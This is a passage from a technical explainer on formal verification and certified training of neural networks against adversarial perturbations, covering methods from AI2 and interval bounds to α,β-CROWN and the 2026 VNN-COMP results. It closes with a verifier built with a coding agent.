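At a ReLU, AI2 splits the shape into the part where the input is positive and the part where it is negative, sets the negative part to zero, and encloses both results in a new shape. Enclosing them usually adds points that no real input produces, but it keeps the work manageable because the number of shapes does not double at every neuron. AI2 can prove more properties by tracking several zonotopes at once, but this takes longer.

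Gehr and colleagues tested whether brightening the lightest pixels of an image could change its label. One picture of an 8 had 84 such pixels, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible brightened versions at ordinary computer precision, and AI2 covered them all in a single pass. It could prove properties of convolutional networks (the usual design for images) with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with 1,200 or more neurons, it took a few minutes, while Reluplex took hours. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced AI2's successor, DeepZ, which handled 88,500 hidden neurons in an average of 133 seconds. Researchers have also kept working on the exact approach, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks.

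Fast, incomplete verifiers can lose a lot of precision. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of them with exact results on small MNIST networks. When each pixel could change only by a limited amount, the best of these verifiers could guarantee safety only up to less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Networks that resist proof

Verification time depends on how a network was trained as well as on its size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. The first was trained adversarially with PGD. On an average image, 546 of its neurons could not be shown to be stable, and verification took an average of 136 seconds per image. The second was trained to lower a proved bound on its loss. It had only 121 such neurons on an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds.

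Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found a more extreme case in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. Their adversarially trained MNIST network classified 99.17% of clean images correctly, but the verifier, given an hour per image, could prove the network safe on only 19 of the first 100. They addressed this by making provability a goal of training.

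They first made the network sparser. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushed many of them towards zero, and then deleted those below 0.001. This left the solver with fewer variables. The verifier could now prove 89.13% of the images safe with a limit of two minutes each, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

They then added a term to the training loss for every neuron:

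−tanh(1 + u × l)

Here l and u are limits on the neuron's input, computed by interval arithmetic, and tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, and the term is close to −1 because their product is positive. For the neuron with limits −2 and 2, the product is −4 and the term is about +0.995. Lowering the loss therefore pushes neurons towards being always on or always off around each training image. On MNIST this made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. With ε = 0.1, the verifier proved 94.33% of images safe, compared with 91.58% for a similar network trained without the term.

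On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the share of images proved safe rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase in proofs mainly to the verifier finishing more of them within two minutes. They also suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons than an MNIST one, in which case making a network easy to verify would limit what it can learn.

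### The aviation case since Reluplex

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that still includes an ACAS Xu benchmark. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, which would allow about two minutes for each of the 171 combinations of network and property that Katz and colleagues tested. Reluplex took longer than that on average for every property it settled. The quickest, property 4, took about five minutes per network. Today's entrants also have better hardware, and most use graphics processors.

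The questions have also become broader. Katz and colleagues had described "global" robustness, which requires any two sufficiently similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, to give similar outputs. Stating this property takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could prove it only for small networks. Until 2026, the competition's specification language could not express relational properties like this one. Version 2.0, released that year, allows specifications that refer to several networks or use one network several times. For ACAS Xu, a specification can now require that the advice not change abruptly when the system switches from one of its 45 networks to the next.

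Certification has been a problem for much longer. The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) quotes a 2003 survey concluding that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint report on using formal methods to assure learned components. Its main example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing, which is much less urgent than avoiding a collision. EASA issued expanded guidance on machine learning in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

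## Putting the proof into the training loss, 2018

A verifier that runs after training is limited by the finished network, and it can often prove very little about adversarially trained ones. Certified training makes the verifier's calculation part of training. At each step, the program computes a proved upper limit on the worst-case loss, then changes the weights to lower that limit. Several groups developed ways to do this between late 2017 and the end of 2018.

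### Three losses

For any training example and any perturbation set,

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

The loss under attack is the loss at the most harmful input that PGD or another attack finds. That input lies in the perturbation set, so its loss cannot exceed the set's maximum. The verified loss is the largest loss over a relaxation of the network, so it cannot be below the true maximum. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma state the same inequality in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

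A low enough verified loss is a proof of robustness. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, and it is below log 2 (about 0.69) exactly when m is positive. If the verified loss for an image is below log 2, the margin is positive even at the worst point of the relaxation, so no perturbation in the set can change the answer. Lowering the verified loss therefore trains the network and works towards a proof in the same calculation. Each proof covers only one image, so the user has to compute the bound again for a new image, but does not have to retrain the network.

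Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, give another reason to prefer the upper bound as a training objective. An optimiser that minimises the loss under attack may settle on weights for which the attack happens to fail, because they look better than they are. When it minimises an upper bound instead, it tends to avoid weights for which the bound is loose, since these look worse than they are.

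The methods differ mainly in the relaxation they use. The small network from the first section is enough to compare them. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a true minimum of 0.5 over the box.

### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit and ignores all connections between neurons. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each layer's box by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width in each direction. A layer with weights W and constants b changes them as follows:

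μ → Wμ + b and r → |W|r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Subtracting the new radius from the new centre gives the lower limit, and adding it gives the upper limit. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits for the next layer.

The term |W|r has the same form as Σ dᵢ|xᵢ| in the robust linear constraint, with the fixed weights replacing the xᵢ and the radii of the uncertain inputs replacing the dᵢ. Interval bound propagation (IBP) therefore solves a small robust optimisation problem exactly at every neuron, but it treats each input to a layer as if it could take its worst value independently of the others.

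In the small network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both neurons' inputs have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they lie between −2 and 2, and the outputs h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is valid, but it doesn't prove robustness because it is negative.

The error comes from combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1). The layer turns the square of inputs into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the diamond's area. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, calls this the wrapping effect and illustrates how quickly the boxes grow when it repeats.

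### The triangle and the backward pass

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept the connections between neurons and relaxed only the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line, and the smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle:

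- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The integer programme of the previous section gives the same triangle if δ may take any value between 0 and 1. Stable neurons need no relaxation. All the constraints are now linear, so linear programming can find the smallest margin. The outputs that satisfy these constraints form a convex polytope that contains the true set of outputs, hence the paper's title.

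For the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The margin is at least 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1.5 because x₂ cancels out, but it is still too loose to prove the property, which is true. At (1, 0), for example, both neurons output 1, while the line allows 1.5.

Solving a separate linear programme for every image and every wrong class at every training step would be far too slow. Wong and Kolter avoided this with duality. Multiplying a linear programme's constraints by suitable numbers and adding them up gives a lower bound on its minimum, as in the calculation above. The dual problem is to find the best multipliers, which give the exact minimum. Any permitted multipliers still give a valid bound, so a simple formula can replace the solver.

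The formula works backwards through the network:

1. Start with each neuron's coefficient in the margin, here −1 and −1.
2. Multiply it by the neuron's slope, which is 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off and u/(u − l) otherwise. Here the slope is ½, giving −½ and −½.
3. For each unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, subtract the height of the upper line at z = 0, times the size of the original coefficient. Here that is 1 for each neuron.
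4. Multiply by the layer's weights to get coefficients for the layer below. Here x₁ gets −½ − ½ = −1 and x₂ gets −½ + ½ = 0.
5. At the input, take the value at the centre of the box and subtract ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Here the value is 0 and the subtracted term is 1.

The result is 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 0 − 1 = −0.5, as before. Ordinary training computes gradients with almost the same backward pass, so the bound for one margin takes about as much computation as a gradient. Standard software can also differentiate the bound with respect to the weights.

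The formula requires l and u for every neuron. Wong and Kolter computed them layer by layer, running the same calculation with each neuron in place of the margin. This step takes the most computation because it requires a pass for every input dimension and every unstable neuron.

### DiffAI

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) started from formal methods in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Their system, DiffAI, uses abstract interpretation during training, with several versions that trade precision against speed.

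A zonotope, the shape with shared terms from the previous section, illustrates why this is possible. On the small network, write x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, with each e between −1 and 1. Between −2 and 2, the ReLU lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, so each output is z/2 + 0.5 plus a new term of size at most 0.5:

- h₁ = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃
- h₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄

The sum is e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄, which is at most 3, so the margin is again at least −0.5. Every number in this calculation comes from the weights by arithmetic, and an optimiser can follow the calculation's gradient.

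According to *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), the first attempts at provable training were limited to networks with at most two convolutional layers. That paper extended DiffAI to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, two much deeper standard designs, by letting the user adjust the precision of the shapes within the network.

### A semidefinite bound

Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the gradient of the margin instead of the neurons' values. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the largest sum of the gradient's absolute entries at any point in the box of allowed images. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient only at the original image, so it can miss a steep drop nearby.

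In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through which neurons are on. Write sⱼ = 1 if neuron j is on and 0 if it is off, and allow any value in between, whether or not a real input produces that pattern. For the small network, the sum of absolute entries is

|s₁ + s₂| + |s₁ − s₂|

This is twice the larger of s₁ and s₂, so it is at most 2. The margin is 2.5 at the centre, so it cannot fall below 0.5, which in this case is the exact minimum.

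With hundreds of neurons, this maximum is hard to compute. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues borrowed a relaxation of MAXCUT. They rewrote the problem as a sum of products of numbers between −1 and 1, then in effect replaced each number with a vector of length at most 1 and each product with a dot product. Numbers are one-dimensional vectors, so the maximum cannot fall, and the new problem, a semidefinite programme, is convex. For the small network, the maximum rises from 2 to 1 + √2, about 2.41. The margin is then at least about 0.09, which is enough for a proof.

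Duality makes this bound trainable too. If M is the matrix of the relaxed problem, which depends only on the weights, and D is its number of rows, the margin can fall by at most

(ε/4) × [D λ(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)]

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all of them are negative. Any choice of the numbers cᵢ gives a valid bound, so training can adjust them along with the weights. The limit on the fall is the same for every image, so it takes one calculation for each pair of classes, or 45 for ten digits.

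The five calculations give the following results for the small network:

| Calculation | Lowest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD started where both ReLUs are off | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Semidefinite bound | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Triangle or zonotope | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Intervals | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The semidefinite bound is not always the tightest. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, one trained on their bound and the other on Wong and Kolter's. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1:

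| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite limit on error | Linear-programme limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-programme bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is useful on the network trained for it and nearly worthless on the other. Much of the tightness therefore comes from training. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later extended the relaxation to ReLU networks of any depth. The new version gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it.

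### A gradient step on the bound

The small network also shows how training can produce a proof. Call its four first-layer weights w₁ to w₄. They start at 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the interval bound on the margin is

2.5 − |w₁| − |w₂| − |w₃| − |w₄| = −1.5

The bound rises fastest when every weight moves towards zero at the same rate. A step of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 and raises the bound to −1.1. Three more steps raise it to −0.7, −0.3 and then 0.1, which is enough for interval arithmetic to prove the whole box safe. Over these four steps, the true minimum rises from 0.5 to 1.3. Ordinary training on the point (0, 0) would not have changed these weights, because both neurons receive 0 there whatever the weights are.

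The same steps can cause errors at other points. Before training, the margin at (2, 0), outside the box, is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so the network assigns that point to the other class. After four steps the margin is 2.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.1, and the network assigns the point to the first class. If the point belongs to the other class, the steps have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If the training data included such a point, its loss would push the weights back up, and training would have to balance that loss against the loss for the box.

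### Results on real images

Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. At ε = 0.1, PGD raised its error rate from 1.80% to 4.11%, and the bound guaranteed that no attack in the box could raise it above 5.82%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had a clean error rate of 1.07%, but PGD raised that to 81.68%, and the bound gave no guarantee. Wong and Kolter's training took about five hours on one graphics processor and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

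Their bound can also screen new images whose correct label is unknown. If it proves that the predicted class stays the same throughout the box around an image, that image cannot be the result of changing a correctly classified image of another class by at most ε. The test flags every image altered in this way, but also some harmless ones.

IBP is much cheaper. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the training data for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. A faster version of Wong and Kolter's method, which they and two co-authors had published earlier in 2018, took two minutes. The low cost let Gowal and colleagues train networks with up to 230,000 hidden neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They checked the test images with an exact solver, using a weaker linear programme when it ran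 out of time, and counted any image they could not settle as a failure. In the table, all figures are accuracies, and the last column is for the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method:

| Test | Ordinary training, clean | IBP, clean | IBP, under PGD | IBP, certified | Wong and Kolter, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.35% | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% | 96.99% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% | 73.08% |
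| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.34% | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 83.34% | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% | 20.79% |

So the loosest relaxation matched or beat a tighter one. Gowal and colleagues explain that the network adapts to the bound during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds alone proved 31.56% of test images safe, and the exact solver added only about half a percentage point. At 2/255 it added almost six points, so the network had adapted less fully to the bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods of 2026 still use interval bounds.

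### Raising ε gradually

IBP does not work if training starts with the full perturbation set. In an untrained network, the intervals can widen at every layer. If each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, a layer can multiply the radius by ten, and five layers could turn a radius of 0.1 into 10,000. The verified loss is then enormous and depends little on the images. Training could lower the loss by shrinking all the weights until the network ignores its input, but the resulting classifier would be useless.

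Gowal and colleagues therefore started with ε = 0, where the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and raised ε slowly to the target. This helps because training can start with a positive bound and keep it positive as the box grows. In the small network, for example, the interval bound is 2.5 − 4ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.625. On CIFAR-10, the increase took half of the 3,200 passes through the training data. In a test on MNIST with ε = 0.4, no network trained without the gradual increase scored above 11.35%, which is what a network would score by labelling every digit a 1.

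They also mixed the two losses:

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss

The weight κ started at 1 and fell to 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result, so the network learned to classify before it had to be provably robust. Training on a larger box than the one used for testing often helped, and the best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 was trained with ε = 0.4.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

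On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it reduced clean accuracy by almost 34 points, and the certified network misclassified about half of the unaltered photographs. Mądry's much larger adversarially trained network was more accurate on clean photographs and under PGD, but its robustness was not proven for any image.

Part of IBP's drawbacks come from how it restricts the weights. Every non-zero weight adds to |W|r, and Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their trained networks were extremely sparse, with most entries near zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. Larger networks could make up for some of this, but their intervals also grow faster, so the gradual increase of ε needs more care.

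Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with each image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. With ε = 1/255, its certified accuracy was 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training.

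## Complete verifiers built on optimised bounds, from 2018

The exact verifiers of 2017 used a general solver for the on–off choices. Since 2018 the most successful complete verifiers have instead used very large numbers of quickly computed bounds, tuned them by numerical optimisation, and split the problem into cases only where a bound is still too loose.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

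Splitting would be unnecessary if a relaxation were tight enough by itself. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how tight the usual convex relaxations can be, which treat each ReLU separately as a function of its own input z. No such relaxation can be tighter than the triangle from the previous section, because the triangle is the smallest convex region around the graph of one ReLU. They also proved that the best dual bound equals the best triangle bound, so switching to the dual problem does not help.

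Fast methods such as Wong and Kolter's only approximate that best bound. Salman and colleagues computed it exactly by solving linear programmes for every neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1 for two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | True error, from an exact solver | Limit from best triangle bound | Limit from fast bound |
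|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 15.86% | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish on the first network, so that network's error is given as a range. The best triangle bound still overstated the error by at least 27 percentage points. It was only about ten points lower than the fast bound, despite all the extra computation.

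The small network has the same problem. Its true minimum margin is 0.5, but the triangle bound is −0.5. A better solver cannot raise this bound, because x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and gives a margin of −0.5.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this limit while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Its method relates a neuron's output to each of its inputs, not just to their weighted sum. In the small network, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum. A neuron with n inputs can have about 2ⁿ such inequalities, so the method searches for useful ones instead of listing them all.

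### Branch and bound

Branch and bound computes a cheap bound and splits the problem only if that bound fails. Mixed-integer solvers already worked this way. In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues set out a general version for neural networks, in which any incomplete verifier can supply the bounds. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the loop:

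1. Put the original problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute a lower bound on its margin.
3. If the bound is positive, drop the problem, because the bound proves it.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and add two new problems to the queue, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the queue is empty, the property holds.

Each split replaces a triangle with an exact straight line, so the bounds tend to improve. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the network is linear and its exact minimum is easy to compute. If that minimum is negative, the property is false.

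On the small network, the first bound is −0.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and h₁ = 0. The second neuron's output is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this case needs no further split.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. With the triangle's upper line for the second neuron, the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). The verifier has to split this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂:
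  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.

Three cases are therefore enough to prove a margin of at least 0.5 on the whole box, whereas the proof by hand used four. The saving can be much greater in larger networks. With 1,000 unstable neurons, a case proved after ten splits covers 2⁹⁹⁰ on–off patterns at once.

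Ren and colleagues recorded search trees of between 163 and 2,535 problems for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They noticed that the bound almost always rises from one split to the next, so checking it after every split wastes time. Their verifier fixes several neurons at once, then searches backwards for the earliest point at which the proof succeeds. On 500 problems this cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

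### Bounds that an optimiser can tune

The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois develops it with several other universities. Its name comes from CROWN, a bounding method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, and from two sets of numbers, α and β, that later versions of the method adjust during the proof.

CROWN works backwards from the output, as Wong and Kolter's method does. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the current version. At each nonlinear step, the program replaces the function with a straight line that lies below it if the coefficient is positive and above it if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin in the box, and its minimum is easy to compute. The method works for any function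 with suitable lines above and below, including sines, products and the softmax used in transformers.

**Slopes (α).** For an unstable ReLU, the line above is the top of the triangle, but the line below can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The small network never needs the lower line, because both of its coefficients are negative. Suppose instead that the margin is 0.5 + h₁ + h₂ − x₁, which has a true minimum of 0.5 over the same box. If both neurons use the same α, then

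margin ≥ 0.5 + αz₁ + αz₂ − x₁ = 0.5 + (2α − 1)x₁ ≥ 0.5 − |2α − 1|

With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. Starting from α = 0, each increase of 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2, until it reaches the exact value of 0.5 at α = 0.5. α-CROWN (2021) adjusts all the slopes in the network together by gradient ascent. It also tunes the slopes that determine l and u for the intermediate neurons.

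**Case multipliers (β).** After a split, the backward pass still minimises over the whole box, including points outside the case. In the modified network, take the case in which both neurons are off. The margin there is 0.5 − x₁, which falls to −0.5 at x₁ = 1. But x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 together require x₁ ≤ 0, so that point does not belong to the case. β-CROWN (2021) adds the two conditions to the margin, each with a multiplier of at least 0:

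0.5 − x₁ + β₁(x₁ + x₂) + β₂(x₁ − x₂)

With β₁ = β₂ = ½, the x₁ and x₂ terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5.

Any multipliers of at least 0 give a valid bound. Inside the case, both brackets are zero or negative, so adding nonnegative multiples of them cannot raise the expression. Its minimum over the box therefore cannot exceed the true minimum margin in the case. With both multipliers at 0, the bound is −0.5; at ¼, it is 0; and at 10, it is −18.5. All three bounds are valid, though the last is useless. Salman and colleagues use the general form of this argument, known as weak duality. Any slope α between 0 and 1 also gives a valid bound, because the resulting line lies below the ReLU.

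A verifier can use gradient ascent to tune its bounds, even though the ascent may stop early or settle on poor values. Rounding errors aside, a badly tuned bound is still valid, so the only risk to the proof is failing to establish a property that is true.

A **cutting plane** is an extra inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. BICCOS (2024) derives such inequalities from cases the search has already proved safe. Suppose the search has proved the small network safe when both neurons are on. In the integer programme described earlier, δ = 1 means a neuron is on, so any remaining counterexample must satisfy δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. The programme also requires h₁ ≤ 2δ₁ and h₂ ≤ 2δ₂. Together these give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, and the margin is at least 0.5 in all the remaining cases at once. The inequality links two neurons, so the single-neuron limit does not apply.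 GCP-CROWN (2022) makes it possible to use cutting planes in the backward pass, again through multipliers that an optimiser can tune.

**Clipping** uses a failed bound to shrink the region the verifier still has to check. The first bound on the small network, 0.5 − x₁, is positive whenever x₁ is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. In that strip, which is a quarter of the box's width, both neurons' inputs lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The new upper lines give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the margin is at least 0.1. This proves the classification correct without splitting, although it does not find the exact minimum.

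The α,β-CROWN team added a method of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. In their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they report that it more than halved the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller is stable.

For networks with few inputs, splitting the input box often works better than splitting neurons. Li and colleagues recommend splitting the input whose coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the box's width along that input, is largest in absolute value. In the small network, x₁ has coefficient −1 and x₂ has coefficient 0, so the rule selects x₁. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of such boxes at once. In a typical run, the program first attacks the network with PGD, then tries a single bound, and starts splitting only if both fail.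 If time runs out, it reports the result as unknown.

### Other ways to search

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is closer to the SMT solvers described earlier. It treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable. When it proves that some combination of states cannot contain a counterexample, it records a clause ruling out that combination and skips every later case that includes it. A clause resembles a BICCOS cut, but it limits which cases the solver visits rather than tightening the numerical bound. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning for individual problems.

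PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagate zonotopes through the network. PyRAT combines several kinds of zonotope with splitting, and accounts for rounding errors when it runs on CPUs. CORA processes many zonotopes together on a GPU and repeatedly narrows down the inputs that might be unsafe.

The verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets. A star set contains the points reached by adding a weighted sum of fixed directions to a centre, with linear constraints on the weights. When a ReLU splits the set in two, each half needs only one more constraint, so the description can stay exact. NNV can also compute the complete set of inputs that violate a specification. However, the number of sets can double at every unstable neuron.

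Semidefinite relaxations avoid the single-neuron limit by including products of different neurons' values. As the previous section showed, such a bound can prove the small network safe without any splits. But it requires one large matrix constraint over all the neurons, which is slow to solve. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only selected products. For a chosen pair of values a and b, they introduce variables p, q and r to stand for a², b² and ab, and require

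r² ≤ pq

The true squares and products always satisfy this condition, so the relaxation is sound. Given the same limits on the variables, its bound is at least as tight as the linear one and at most as tight as the full semidefinite one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the relaxation was competitive with α,β-CROWN, and on a fully connected MNIST network it was orders of magnitude faster than the semidefinite method. Maleki and colleagues also tried running faster relaxations first and using slower ones only for the wrong classes not yet ruled out. This matched the semidefinite method's certified accuracy in up to 86.3% less time per image. However, these relaxations are incomplete without splitting.

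### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, gives each verifier a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an unknown result scored zero. Finishing early earned no bonus. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost and rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best entrant got 100.

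The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems, and thirteen tools took part. The maximum score was 2,400. These are the top six, with two others for comparison:

| Place | Verifier | Main method | Score | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Optimised linear bounds, splitting | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Mixture of methods, splitting | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
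| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Attack and optimised bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The rankings partly reflect how many benchmarks each team entered. CORA and nnenum, for example, entered about half as many as α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT also lost many points through wrong answers on a benchmark of sentence classifiers.

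SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, built it as a baseline from a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN. It found almost as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmark designers had removed problems that plain CROWN could prove.

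### A verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming, and has its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Its score was 97% of that of α,β-CROWN, whose methods had taken many researchers years to develop. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, which Bak had first published in 2021, and it finished eleventh.

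This is good evidence that building a competitive verifier has become much easier, but weaker evidence that an agent can invent new verification methods, since most of Vibecheck's components come from published work. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". They are also experts who had public benchmarks to test against.

The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, which is encouraging for a program written largely by AI. However, they can normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. As verifiers become quicker to write, checking their answers is likely to become a larger share of the work.

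### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 specifications allowed small changes to a single image, affecting anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications.

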